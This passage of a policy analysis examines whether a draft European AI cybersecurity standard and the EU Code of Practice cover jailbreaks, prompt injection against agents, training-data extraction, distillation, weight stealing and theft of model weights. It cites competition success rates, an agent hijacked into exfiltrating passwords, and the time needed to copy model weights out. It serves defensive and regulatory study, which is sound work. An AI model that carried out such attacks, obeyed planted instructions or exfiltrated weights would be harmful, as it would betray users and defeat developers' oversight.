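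Signatories of the Code have a better argument. Its fourth recital recognises that they "may be able to rely on international standards" that cover its provisions (quoted from the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Code). But the wording is cautious, and prEN 18282 will be a European standard, while the Commission uses "international" for the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

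This second problem may not be serious. Under the Code's ninth recital, readers should interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. It would be odd to accept an ISO document but reject a European one that served that purpose better.

The second recital is a bigger obstacle because it limits the Code's chapter to providers of systemic-risk models "and not AI systems", which are what the draft covers. Under the same recital, signatories should still consider the system architecture and other software into which the model may be integrated, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Tests of a whole system could help with that.

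If the AI Office accepted the argument, the provider could use the standard to meet whichever provisions of the Code it covered, but would have to meet the others in some other way. Like any other signatory, the provider would then have a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but no presumption of conformity, because the Code does not create one and so cannot extend one to the standard.

A provider outside the Code must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It is freer to choose its own approach but has more to explain. It can use prEN 18282 as part of that approach, and the records named in the headings of clause 12 are the kind of documents an official would want to see.

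A finished standard would also help the provider show that its methods were generally accepted. In its request, the European Commission defines the state of the art as technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice, and approval of a standard by national bodies across Europe is fairly good evidence of that acceptance. The draft is weaker evidence. According to its cover page, it may change without notice and nobody should refer to it as a European Standard, so a provider that used the May 2026 version would have to check its work against the final text.

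Under the Commission's definition, the state of the art does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. A standard written on that basis may lag behind the best defences available to a company training one of the most capable models. An official could accept the provider's file as proof of sound ordinary practice and still find the security inadequate for that model.

The file would also be incomplete because the draft leaves out conventional security. The provider would need separate evidence about its servers, buildings and staff access, and the Commission would judge all of it together.

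## How well does the standard cover attacks made through a model's inputs and outputs?

The draft standard comes closest to meeting a model provider's needs on system-level attacks, which target a running AI system through its inputs and outputs. An attacker can type into a text box or plant text on a web page that the system will read later, without having to break into a server or bribe an employee. Gemini is vulnerable to these attacks whether it is ranking applicants or summarising football reports.

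The relevant clauses are 10.3 (adversarial attacks or model evasion), 10.4 (confidentiality attacks) and 10.6 (generative models), along with the tests in clauses 11.5 to 11.8. They can be judged only from their headings and from the definitions in CEN's free sample, which cover most of the attacks.

### Adversarial examples

An image classifier uses the brightness of every pixel to compute a score for each possible label. An attacker who knows the model can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the correct label's score, and then shift every pixel slightly in that direction. Each change is too small to notice, but the effects add up over a hundred thousand pixels. Formally, the attacker looks for a change δ to an input x that is smaller than some limit ε but makes the model's answer f(x + δ) differ from f(x).

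The draft defines an adversarial example in terms of a "small perturbation" and artificial noise, which describes this attack well. The definition suits a high-risk system such as a medical scanner, where a wrong label is itself harmful.

Systemic-risk models that accept images can make the same kind of mistake, but the consequences are usually smaller. The Code (Future of Life Institute edition) lists four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. A model might contribute to these risks by answering a question it should have refused, but not by mistaking a panda for a gibbon.

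### Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters that check the prompt and the answer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the forbidden answer anyway, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. The draft's list of definitions has no entry for "jailbreak".

The definition of an adversarial example fits jailbreaks poorly. It compares the input with "a typical or expected input", but a chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no typical input. The change also need not be small, since a jailbreak can run to several pages when the plain request would be one sentence.

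Two other definitions fit jailbreaks better. A jailbreak counts as model evasion if the system's correct behaviour would have been to refuse. It also counts as direct prompt injection if the answer is contrary to the system's intended use. That use is easy to state for a recruitment tool, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to give the AI Office a specification of how the model should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions. A tester could use that document to decide what counts as a successful attack.

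Clause 10.3 could cover jailbreaks, because its heading includes model evasion. The testing clause is less likely to cover them. Its heading is "Adversarial testing", one of its subclauses is about identifying "relevant adversarial attacks", and a note in the definitions says that adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples. A provider that read this wording literally could test its model against small perturbations but not jailbreaks.

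All these definitions also assume there is a bad input to find. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can split the work into twenty harmless-looking requests. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, argues that Article 15 itself has this weakness, because its list of attacks concentrates on tampering at particular points and fits poorly with harm that builds up over a series of innocent actions. The analysis is nearly as critical of the Code, because filters and refusals also work best against a single harmful request. It finds more promise in restricting who can use the most capable models and widening access only after evidence of safe use.

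### Is a paying user an "unauthorised third party"?

Article 15(5) protects high-risk systems against "unauthorised third parties". An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is clearly one, since they are neither the provider nor the employer using the tool. It is less clear whether the term covers a subscriber who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the subscriber has a contract with the provider, a password and permission to enter any prompt.

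Attackers commonly use AI models to target others. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state used agents based on the company's Claude models against other organisations. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account.

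On a narrow reading, Article 15(5) does not apply to customers, because they are parties to the contract and have authorised access. Getting round safety rules might then be a matter of robustness, which the Act treats separately from cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* describes robustness in this context as a system's ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to bypass its safeguards. If so, the problem may belong in another standard, because prEN 18282 supports only the cybersecurity paragraph.

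However, the wording of the robustness paragraph, Article 15(4), makes this difficult. It concerns "errors, faults or inconsistencies" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*), a phrase that doesn't naturally describe deliberate attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) assigns intentional attacks to Article 15(5) and treats jailbreaks as a cybersecurity problem.

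On a broad reading, what matters is what the person does. Permission to use a chatbot does not include permission to defeat its safety rules, just as a hotel guest's key does not entitle them to pick the lock of the minibar. The draft offers some support for this view:

- Its definition of "attack" includes making "unauthorized use of an asset" and does not require an outsider.
- Its definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties" instead of unauthorised ones. The phrase comes from Recital 76 of the Act, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes in its questions for providers of recruitment tools.
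- A note explains that in an indirect prompt injection the instructions do not come from the user, which implies that in a direct one they do.

The broad reading is more convincing, but the text does not settle the matter. By "malicious third parties", the note may mean people such as a stranger who types into a bank's public chatbot, who would be both a third party and a user. The draft's introduction also returns to "unauthorized third parties" when it describes the level of security to aim for, although it tells providers to take foreseeable misuse into account.

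A model provider's own duty does not depend on the answer, because Article 55(1)(d) does not mention third parties. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* also includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the matters that cybersecurity protection should consider, regardless of who is responsible. Nolte and colleagues likewise interpret the cyberattacks relevant to Article 55 as including the kinds in Article 15.

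The Code, by contrast, addresses jailbreaking under its safety commitment, Commitment 5, where Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its security commitment, Commitment 6, concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft. A signatory that tested its model against jailbreaks under clause 10.3 could use the results to support its safety case, but they would do little to show that it had met Commitment 6.

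Developers also test for the two problems separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a report on the model's capabilities and safety) reports different evaluations for harmful requests from users, malicious use of agents and resistance to prompt injection. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so a single "adversarial testing" score would hide those differences.

Even the result of a jailbreak test can be disputed. In 2026 a researcher presented what looked like a successful jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. An attack would succeed under the draft's definition of model evasion if the model gave any answer it should have refused, but under the Code it also matters whether the answer adds to a systemic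 risk.

### Indirect prompt injection

The "third party" problem does not arise with an indirect prompt injection, such as the hidden instruction in a CV, because the attacker is an outsider and the victim is usually the user. The draft's definition fits general-purpose models as written, whether the attack belongs under clause 10.3 or clause 10.6.

Agents make the attack more serious because they can act on the planted instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* gives an example in which hidden text on a website prompted Google's coding agent, Antigravity, to collect a user's passwords and code and send them out. This would be a confidentiality attack as well as an injection. The draft has a separate term, "model input theft", for extracting or disclosing what a user has given to a model.

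*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, an assistant had to check a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing email and wanted the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

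In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action and a language model judged the answer. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures overstate the danger of any single attempt in real life, because the participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The figures may understate the danger in another respect, because each attack had only one turn and participants could not adjust to the agent's reply and try again within the same conversation.

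The models in the competition are no longer the newest, and later results are mostly better. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers two later models.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
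| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with extra safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

In a separate test of browser agents, every attack on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. The result is notable because OpenAI had said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved, but it applies only to one developer's model in its own software.

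The same model can thus look perfectly safe or very vulnerable depending on the setting and the number of attempts. The choice of scenarios matters too. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time, yet even 200 attempts produced a success only 78.6% of the time. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, and a provider could improve its score by testing more of the hard ones. To be meaningful, the "acceptance criteria" in clause 11.9 would need to specify the setting, the scenarios and the number of attempts, but that clause has room for only a few lines.

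One successful attack on a systemic-risk model can also affect more systems. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks from the competition on the other models. Those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A weakness in an underlying model can also appear in thousands of products at once, so it can affect far more people than the employers who bought a particular recruitment tool.

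AI companies also face a danger with no real equivalent for most high-risk systems, because they use agents in their own research. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that an attacker could hijack one of these agents to steal models and code, much as a disloyal employee might. The Code counts untrustworthy models inside the company among "insider threats" and requires measures such as sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. But prEN 18282 covers the system a provider places on the market, so a company that followed it for its products could leave out its internal agents.

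Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injections is not enough. They say developers should also restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from decisions about what to do next. The provider of a recruitment tool can do both because it controls the software around the model. Google can do both for its own apps and internal agents, but it cannot decide which tools another company connects to Gemini.

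### Working out what was in the training data

A model can reveal some of its training data. One method of membership inference compares how well the model predicts each word of a record, such as an old job application, with how well it predicts similar texts that it wasn't trained on. Unusually good predictions for the record suggest that it was in the training data.

The attacker can also try to make the model reproduce its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about 200 dollars on queries to ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 passages that it had memorised word for word. Data can also leak without an attack. In 2021, the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda revealed users' names and home addresses in ordinary conversations, according to *Regulating AI Agents*.

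The draft covers deliberate extraction well. It treats membership inference and the extraction of training data as confidentiality attacks under clause 10.4, and clause 11.6 has a separate heading for confidentiality testing.

The techniques work on general-purpose models too, but the harm is different. A recruitment tool may have been trained on a few thousand applications from identifiable people who expected the employer to keep their details private. A systemic-risk model is trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it already public. It may still have memorised private material and could leak someone's address, but such a leak would mainly harm that person and is unlikely to be a systemic risk on its own.

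The Code reflects this difference. Signatories consider privacy, among other areas, when they look for systemic risks, but the Code's security measures mostly protect the model's parameters and mention training data only in connection with tampering. Recital 115 does suggest securing "data sets", so a provider that applied clause 10.4 to its training data could cite this as evidence of following the recital. It would probably also be doing more than the Code's security commitment requires.

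### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker can copy a model's behaviour by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. AI developers call this distillation and often do it legitimately with their own models. The copy has different weights and may have a different design, but it can learn a good part of what the original does.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of carrying out distillation attacks on Claude. According to its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. On average, that is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could be normal for a busy customer. A limit on each account would therefore have achieved little, and Anthropic had to recognise that the accounts were linked.

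An attacker can also use a model's answers to calculate some of its weights, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. At each step, a language model converts the text so far into a list of h numbers. Its last layer, a table of weights W, turns this list into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but each set of scores comes from only h numbers, so the sets vary in at most h independent directions. With enough sets of scores, the researchers could count those directions to find h, and then reconstruct W up to an unknown linear transformation.

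The researchers recovered this layer for two of OpenAI's older models, Ada and Babbage, for less than 20 dollars. They estimated that the same attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than 2,000 dollars. The attack relied on details about the scores that the interface made available, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. It recovered only one layer out of many, so the researchers were still far from being able to run the models.

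The draft's definition of "model theft" fits the second technique fairly closely. It covers copying a model, its parameters or "sufficient parts thereof" through repeated inputs, as well as through direct access to the weights. Whether one layer is a sufficient part is debatable. The definition fits distillation less well, because the attacker copies the model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. But the definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting information about "proprietary system behaviour", so clause 10.4 probably covers both techniques.

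If someone copies a recruitment tool, its provider loses business, and applicants may be able to practise on the copy. Copying a systemic-risk model is worse because the copier gains some of its dangerous capabilities and doesn't have to keep any of its safeguards.

The Code contains little about distillation. It requires signatories to harden the interfaces to models whose parameters are not public, for example by limiting output. But the stated purpose is to prevent the exfiltration of parameters, which the Code defines as access to or transfer of the weights or associated assets, and a distiller takes neither the weights nor those assets. One could argue that the Code's terms "model theft" and "unauthorised access" are broad enough to cover distillation, especially when the accounts are fraudulent, but its specific measures are aimed at exfiltration. The draft is clearer than the Code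 on this point.

### Which clauses would carry over?

Clause 10.4 would transfer best to general-purpose models, at least those that people can use only through the provider's interface. Typical defences against copying, such as returning less detailed scores and looking for groups of linked accounts, do not depend on what the customer uses the model for. If the five subclauses contain such measures, a model provider could adopt them almost unchanged and fill a gap in the Code. The measures would serve no purpose once the provider published the weights, because anyone could then download the model instead of copying it by collecting its answers.

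A model provider could use the part of clause 10.3 on model evasion if it replaced the system's intended purpose with its own specification of what the model should refuse. Measures against small perturbations would mainly help models that process images or sound. The provider would also need to do more than the tests named in clause 11's headings. The Code requires testers to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model, which resembles the draft's heading on "attacker knowledge assumptions". But the Code also expects testers to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time, and it suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. In most cases, it expects independent outside evaluators too. None of the headings in clause 11 points to similar requirements.

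Clause 10.6 covers the most relevant subject but has the least space for it, at most about a page. Anything it requires against direct prompt injection could apply to a model as well as a system. Its measures against indirect injection would apply only partly to a model, because the strongest ones restrict the tools and data around it. A model provider could apply those measures to its own products and internal agents, but would have to rely on other companies to apply them to products built on its model.

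## Does the standard protect model weights from theft?

Someone who steals the files containing Gemini's weights has the model itself, whereas a customer who copies it by collecting its answers gets only an imitation. The thief can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, or train it further until it no longer refuses anything. The draft standard's definitions include this kind of theft, but its introduction leaves the security of the computers that store the weights to other rules. Those rules have large gaps for developers of systemic-risk models.

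### What counts as model theft?

CEN-CENELEC's definition of model theft covers copying a model or its parameters "through direct access" or by querying the system. The draft defines model weights separately, with a note that its references to parameters can include them. By these definitions alone, a burglar who steals a disk containing the weights from a data centre has committed model theft.

It is less clear that the draft requires anyone to stop the burglar. A note classes model theft as a confidentiality attack, which would put it under clause 10.4. But according to another note, confidentiality attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". The burglar doesn't exploit any of these. Neither does a hacker who logs into a storage server with a stolen password, unless the server's login page counts as an interface of the AI system.

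The introduction says more directly that conventional security requirements for the infrastructure supporting AI systems "remain applicable but are outside the scope of this document". The draft defines conventional cybersecurity as cybersecurity that is not specific to AI.

Stealing weights is specific to AI only in what the thief takes. A thief could use the same methods, such as a phishing email and a stolen password, to get into a customer database.

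Some of the public text supports deciding whether the standard covers a theft by what is stolen. The definition of an attack includes attempts to steal an asset, and the normative Annex D, headed "AI-specific assets", almost certainly includes the weights. A note on cybersecurity risk mentions vulnerabilities in the system "or its supporting infrastructure". Another note describes the system's environment as "the asset landscape which needs protection as prevention".

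The introduction is still better evidence of the standard's scope, because it addresses scope directly, while the definitions only explain terms. The phrase "through direct access" also seems to come from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, from which CEN-CENELEC adapted the definition. CEN-CENELEC lists only two changes, the mention of parameters and the note about confidentiality attacks. Since direct access is not one of them, the phrase is weak evidence that the committee meant to write requirements for storage servers.

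The text of clause 10.4.1, "Prevent", is not public. It may include a sentence or two about access to the weights, but judging by the page numbers, it covers all kinds of confidentiality attack in little more than a page. If it doesn't address access to the weights, a provider could follow the whole standard and still keep its weights on a server that nobody has updated for years.

### Why leave out conventional security?

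For most products, the exclusion is sensible. The company behind the recruitment tool has to update its servers, manage its staff's passwords and keep malware off its laptops, just as it would if it sold holiday-booking software. General security standards already cover these tasks. Covering them again in an AI standard would make it longer and might contradict the general standards.

In one heading in Annex B, CEN-CENELEC recommend including "AI considerations" in the information security management system, the set of policies and controls an organisation uses to manage its security. But the annex is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still follow the standard.

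For many products, the other half comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Its Article 12 sets three conditions under which a high-risk AI system that it covers counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15:

- The product meets the essential security requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I.
- The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements in Part II of the same annex.
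- The product's EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The last condition means that a provider must also address data poisoning, not just update its software. Recital 77 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Recital 77*) likewise states that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should cover attempts by unauthorised people to interfere with the AI system. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the two laws as complementary because the Cyber Resilience Act adds technical detail to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity", while Article 15 still covers accuracy and robustness.

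The timing also fits, because the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, nine days after the high-risk duties begin for recruitment tools and other Annex III systems. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24 hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*.

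Even high-risk systems can fall into a gap between the EU's laws on product security and organisational security. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance of July 2026 distinguishes software products from services that are merely provided remotely. If employers use the recruitment tool only through a website, it may count as a service and fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on the security of important organisations, covers some online services, but usually only if the company is at least medium-sized. A small company with a web-only tool could therefore fall outside both laws and have to meet only the AI Act's general requirement for appropriate security.

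### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover a developer's own computers?

A developer of a systemic-risk model produces the weights on a training cluster, a large group of linked computers. It then keeps copies in storage, in backups and on the machines researchers use for experiments, so a thief can get the weights by stealing any one copy.

The Cyber Resilience Act does little to protect most of these copies, because it applies to products on the market. It also covers "remote data processing", meaning processing on distant computers that a product needs in order to work. But under recital 11, a manufacturer does not have to manage the risks to its "network and information systems as a whole". A training cluster is part of that network, and an app on a customer's phone does not depend on the cluster once training is over.

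The Cyber Resilience Act may, however, cover the servers that answer customers. The recital gives the example of a mobile app that relies on an interface or database provided by the manufacturer. The Gemini app works in a similar way, since it sends the user's question to Google's servers and displays the reply. Those servers hold the weights, so measures that Google took to secure them under the Act would also make the weights harder to steal. Google would not have to apply the same measures to a backup of the weights in another building, or to a newer model that it had not yet put into any product.

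Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks associated with a product and take them into account during planning, design, development and production. Theft of the weights is hard to fit under this duty, even though much of the development happens on the developer's training cluster, because a phone with the Gemini app on it is no less secure when a stranger has a copy of the model. Tampering fits better, because it could make the app itself dangerous.

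The Cyber Resilience Act is even less likely to apply to a developer that offers its model only through a website or a programming interface, because the developer may not be selling a product. The Commission's guidance on what counts as a product is not binding, as TechInformed points out, so a court could decide differently.

### Does the NIS2 Directive?

The EU's 2022 NIS2 Directive looks more promising because it regulates organisations rather than products. Article 21 requires them to manage risks to the systems they "use for their operations or for the provision of their services". A training cluster fits that description well. The required measures include access control, staff security, protection of the systems' physical environment and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication and encryption. Copying the weights would count as an incident because the directive's definition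 includes any event that compromises the confidentiality of stored data.

The directive applies only to the kinds of organisation listed in its two annexes. These include airports, hospitals, waste companies and food businesses. AI developers are not listed, so a developer is covered only if it also belongs to one of the listed categories.

The directive covers Google because it runs a search engine and sells cloud computing, both of which are on the list. It also covers Meta because social networks are listed too. But the duty falls on a particular legal entity, so if one subsidiary runs the search engine and another trains the models on its own computers, the second could argue that the directive does not cover it.

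A company that only develops models and sells access to them is harder to classify, but it might be a cloud provider. The directive defines cloud computing as a digital service that gives customers on-demand, remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals include software offered as a service. A paid interface to a model resembles this, since thousands of customers share the same machines and can use more or less of them as they need. But these customers are buying answers from one model and cannot decide what the machines run. The directive is unclear on whether such a service counts as cloud computing.

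The category of data centre providers is less helpful. Recital 35 excludes "in-house corporate data centres" that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. If the developer rents its computers instead, the category may cover the provider, but the provider does not control which of the developer's employees can open the weights.

The directive also lists research organisations, defined as those whose main goal is applied research or experimental development for commercial use. That might describe a young AI laboratory, but it fits less well once the company earns most of its income from subscriptions. The category is also of little use for regulating a laboratory based only in the United States. The directive requires foreign cloud providers and search engines that serve the EU to appoint a representative there, but it has no such rule for research organisations.

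Where the directive applies, it covers much of what is missing. The company must report a significant incident within 24 hours, give more details within 72 hours and normally submit a final report within a month after that. When choosing its security measures, it must consider how severely an incident could affect society as well as itself, which can include the dangers of a stolen model. But Article 21 does not mention weights or require stronger protection as models become more capable, and national authorities supervise compliance rather than the AI Office.

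Developers can voluntarily adopt a general security standard, and most large companies follow one. But any legal requirement to protect weights specifically has to come from Article 55 of the AI Act, with the details set out in the Code.

### The draft and the Code, objective by objective

Appendices 4.1 to 4.3 of the Code list 14 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Appendix 4.1 covers conventional security, 4.2 covers the stored weights, and 4.3 covers the software and people with access to them. Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 apply to "unreleased" weights, which presumably include those of a model that customers can use but not download.

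The table compares these objectives, from the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, with the public parts of the draft. "Covered" means a heading among the draft's requirements appears to deal with the objective. "Named only" means the public text or a heading mentions the problem or what needs protection, but shows no measure for it. "Absent" means neither applies.

| The Code's objective | Example of a measure in the Code | The draft | Basis |
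|---|---|---|---|
| **4.1** Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor authentication | Absent | Text: the introduction excludes infrastructure |
| Reduce social engineering | Filtering emails for phishing | Absent | Text: same exclusion |
| Reduce malware and misuse of portable devices | Rules on removable media | Absent | Text: same exclusion |
| Reduce exploitation of software vulnerabilities and malicious code | Regular updates | Named only | Text: definition of malicious code hidden in a model |
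| **4.2** Account for every copy of the weights | A register of devices and locations | Named only | Headings: assets (6.3 and Annex D) |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management and alerts | Named only | Text: "direct access" in the definition of model theft |
| Prevent access in storage and transit | Encryption | Named only | Text: same definition |
| Prevent access during temporary storage | Decryption only into memory that does not keep data | Named only | Text: same definition |
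| Prevent access during use | Confidential computing | Named only | Text: same definition |
| Prevent physical access | Restricted entry and inspections | Absent | Text: the introduction excludes infrastructure |
| **4.3** Prevent unnecessary access through interfaces | Authorisation of people and software, checked every six months | Named only | Text: definition of confidentiality |
| Reduce vulnerabilities and leaks in interfaces | Security reviews of the software | Covered | Headings 10.4 and 11.6, with the note on interfaces |
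| Reduce theft of weights through interfaces | Limits on the output rate | Covered | Headings 10.4 and 11.6, with the note on outputs |
| Reduce risks from insiders and hijacked accounts | Fewer people with direct access | Absent | No text or heading |

Both "covered" entries are generous. The draft's headings and notes fit the interface customers use to query a model. But the Code also applies to the developer's internal tools, such as a program that loads the weights for an experiment, and the public parts of the draft don't mention these.

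The difference is clearest in the five "named only" entries on access and copies in Appendix 4.2. Four of them are based on the phrase "direct access", while the Code distinguishes what can happen to the weights at each stage.

The Code begins by requiring a register of every device and location where model weights are stored, because a company cannot protect copies it has forgotten about. The draft's headings on assets suggest that it will require an inventory too, but the provider of a recruitment tool could meet that requirement with the single entry "model weights".

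The Code also requires encryption with at least 256-bit security. Nobody can find a key that strong by trying all the possibilities, so a thief would try to steal the key instead. The Code therefore requires the developer to keep keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed so that software cannot simply copy them out.

Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model runs. The processor needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer, and an administrator with enough rights could normally read them from the computer's memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area of the hardware that the administrator's software cannot read. Before the decryption key is released, the hardware provides signed evidence of which program is running there, a check called attestation. If someone has replaced the approved program with one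 that saves the weights to a disk, the evidence will not match and the program will not get the key.

The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", and a signatory can introduce the Code's measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. A signatory can also replace most of the listed measures, provided it explains to the AI Office how the replacements achieve the same objective. The draft also lets a provider justify an alternative technique, but its public text does not require the alternative to achieve the same result.

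### How long does it take to steal two terabytes?

The size of a large model offers some protection. The time t needed to copy it over a network is

t = N × b / r,

where N is the number of weights, b the number of bytes for each weight and r the transfer rate. Suppose a model has one trillion weights of two bytes each. Its files then take up two trillion bytes, or two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, the transfer takes two million seconds, which is about 23 days.

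| Transfer rate | Time for two terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 33 minutes |

A developer that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding the weights may lengthen a theft from half an hour to several weeks. This is the reasoning behind the output rate limits in Appendix 4.3 of the Code.

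Suppose an outsider uses a phishing email to get a password from one of the developer's engineers, then starts copying out the model weights at one megabyte per second. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code has measures against nearly every step. Email filtering might stop the message, and multi-factor authentication might make the password useless (both Appendix 4.1). If the attacker gets in, the engineer may not be among the few people authorised to access the weights (4.3). Copying them to an unmanaged device should trigger an alert, and the attacker can't read encrypted files without the key (4.2). If all of this fails, the rate limit gives the developer's security team 23 days to notice the transfer.

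Most of the draft's relevant headings cover preparation. The provider would list the weights as an asset (6.3 and Annex D), identify theft as a threat (8.2) and assess the risk (9.2). Clauses 10.4.2 and 10.4.3, on detecting and responding to confidentiality attacks, would matter most during the 23 days. But if the note about outputs and interfaces limits clause 10.4, the provider could comply by monitoring for suspicious customer queries while the weights were stolen through another part of the network.

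A rate limit is also hard to apply because a popular chatbot legitimately sends out a lot of data. If a million people each receive 100 bytes of text per second, the total is 100 megabytes per second, and the theft adds only 1%. The developer would do better to set a separate, much lower limit for the machines that only store the weights, which have little reason to send anything to the outside world. It cannot do the same for the machines that answer customers, since they need both the weights and an outside connection.

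The thief can also make the files smaller. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two loses some quality but cuts the transfer to under six days. Or the thief can avoid the network by copying the two terabytes to a portable drive. The Code addresses this with rules on removable media and physical access, two of the subjects missing from the public parts of the draft.

### How have weights leaked so far?

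Several leaks are well documented, although the models were much weaker than today's best. In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which offers AI tools for writing and making images. The weights of its image generator soon spread through file-sharing networks.

Meta, by contrast, began in February 2023 to share the weights of its language model LLaMA with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

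In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model.

None of these leaks depended on studying a model's answers. Appendix 4.1 of the Code addresses attacks like the NovelAI intrusion, but the draft's introduction excludes them. The other two leaks are harder to address under either document, because the weights had already left the developer's premises with its permission. Encryption does not stop a recipient who has the key from leaking the weights. With a register of copies, Meta and Mistral would at least have known who held the files, and Mistral had put a watermark in its copies, which can help to trace a leak.

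### What happens once the weights are public?

Meta let anyone who accepted its licence download LLaMA's successor. Once a developer does this, the weights no longer need protection from theft. According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, Commitment 6 therefore requires signatories to maintain their security measures for a model only until its weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. A developer that plans to publish a model next month still has to protect it until then. This matters because the developer may find a dangerous capability in the final tests and decide not to publish.

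The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. A thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. As downloadable models improve, the commitment will stop covering older closed models.

The exemption does not specify how to compare two models. One model may be worse than another at most tasks but better at finding security holes in software. Since the Code exists to reduce systemic risk, it makes more sense to compare the capabilities that create such risks than average scores.

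The Code also does not specify who must have made the weights available. On a literal reading, the developer's duty to protect a stolen model could end as soon as the thief posted it online. The posting could also exempt other companies' weaker models. This has some logic, because guarding a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. The developer would still have to protect its other models, and a judge or official might be reluctant to let it benefit from its own failure.

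The public text of the draft has no similar cut-off, and a high-risk system may have less need for one. The model the recruitment company downloaded was public from the start, so nobody would break in to steal it. The version the company trained further on old applications is not public. Under the Code's logic, it would hardly be worth protecting, because far more capable models are free to download. But it is the only version that matters to the applicants, because it may have memorised some of what they wrote.

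## Does the standard protect the training pipeline?

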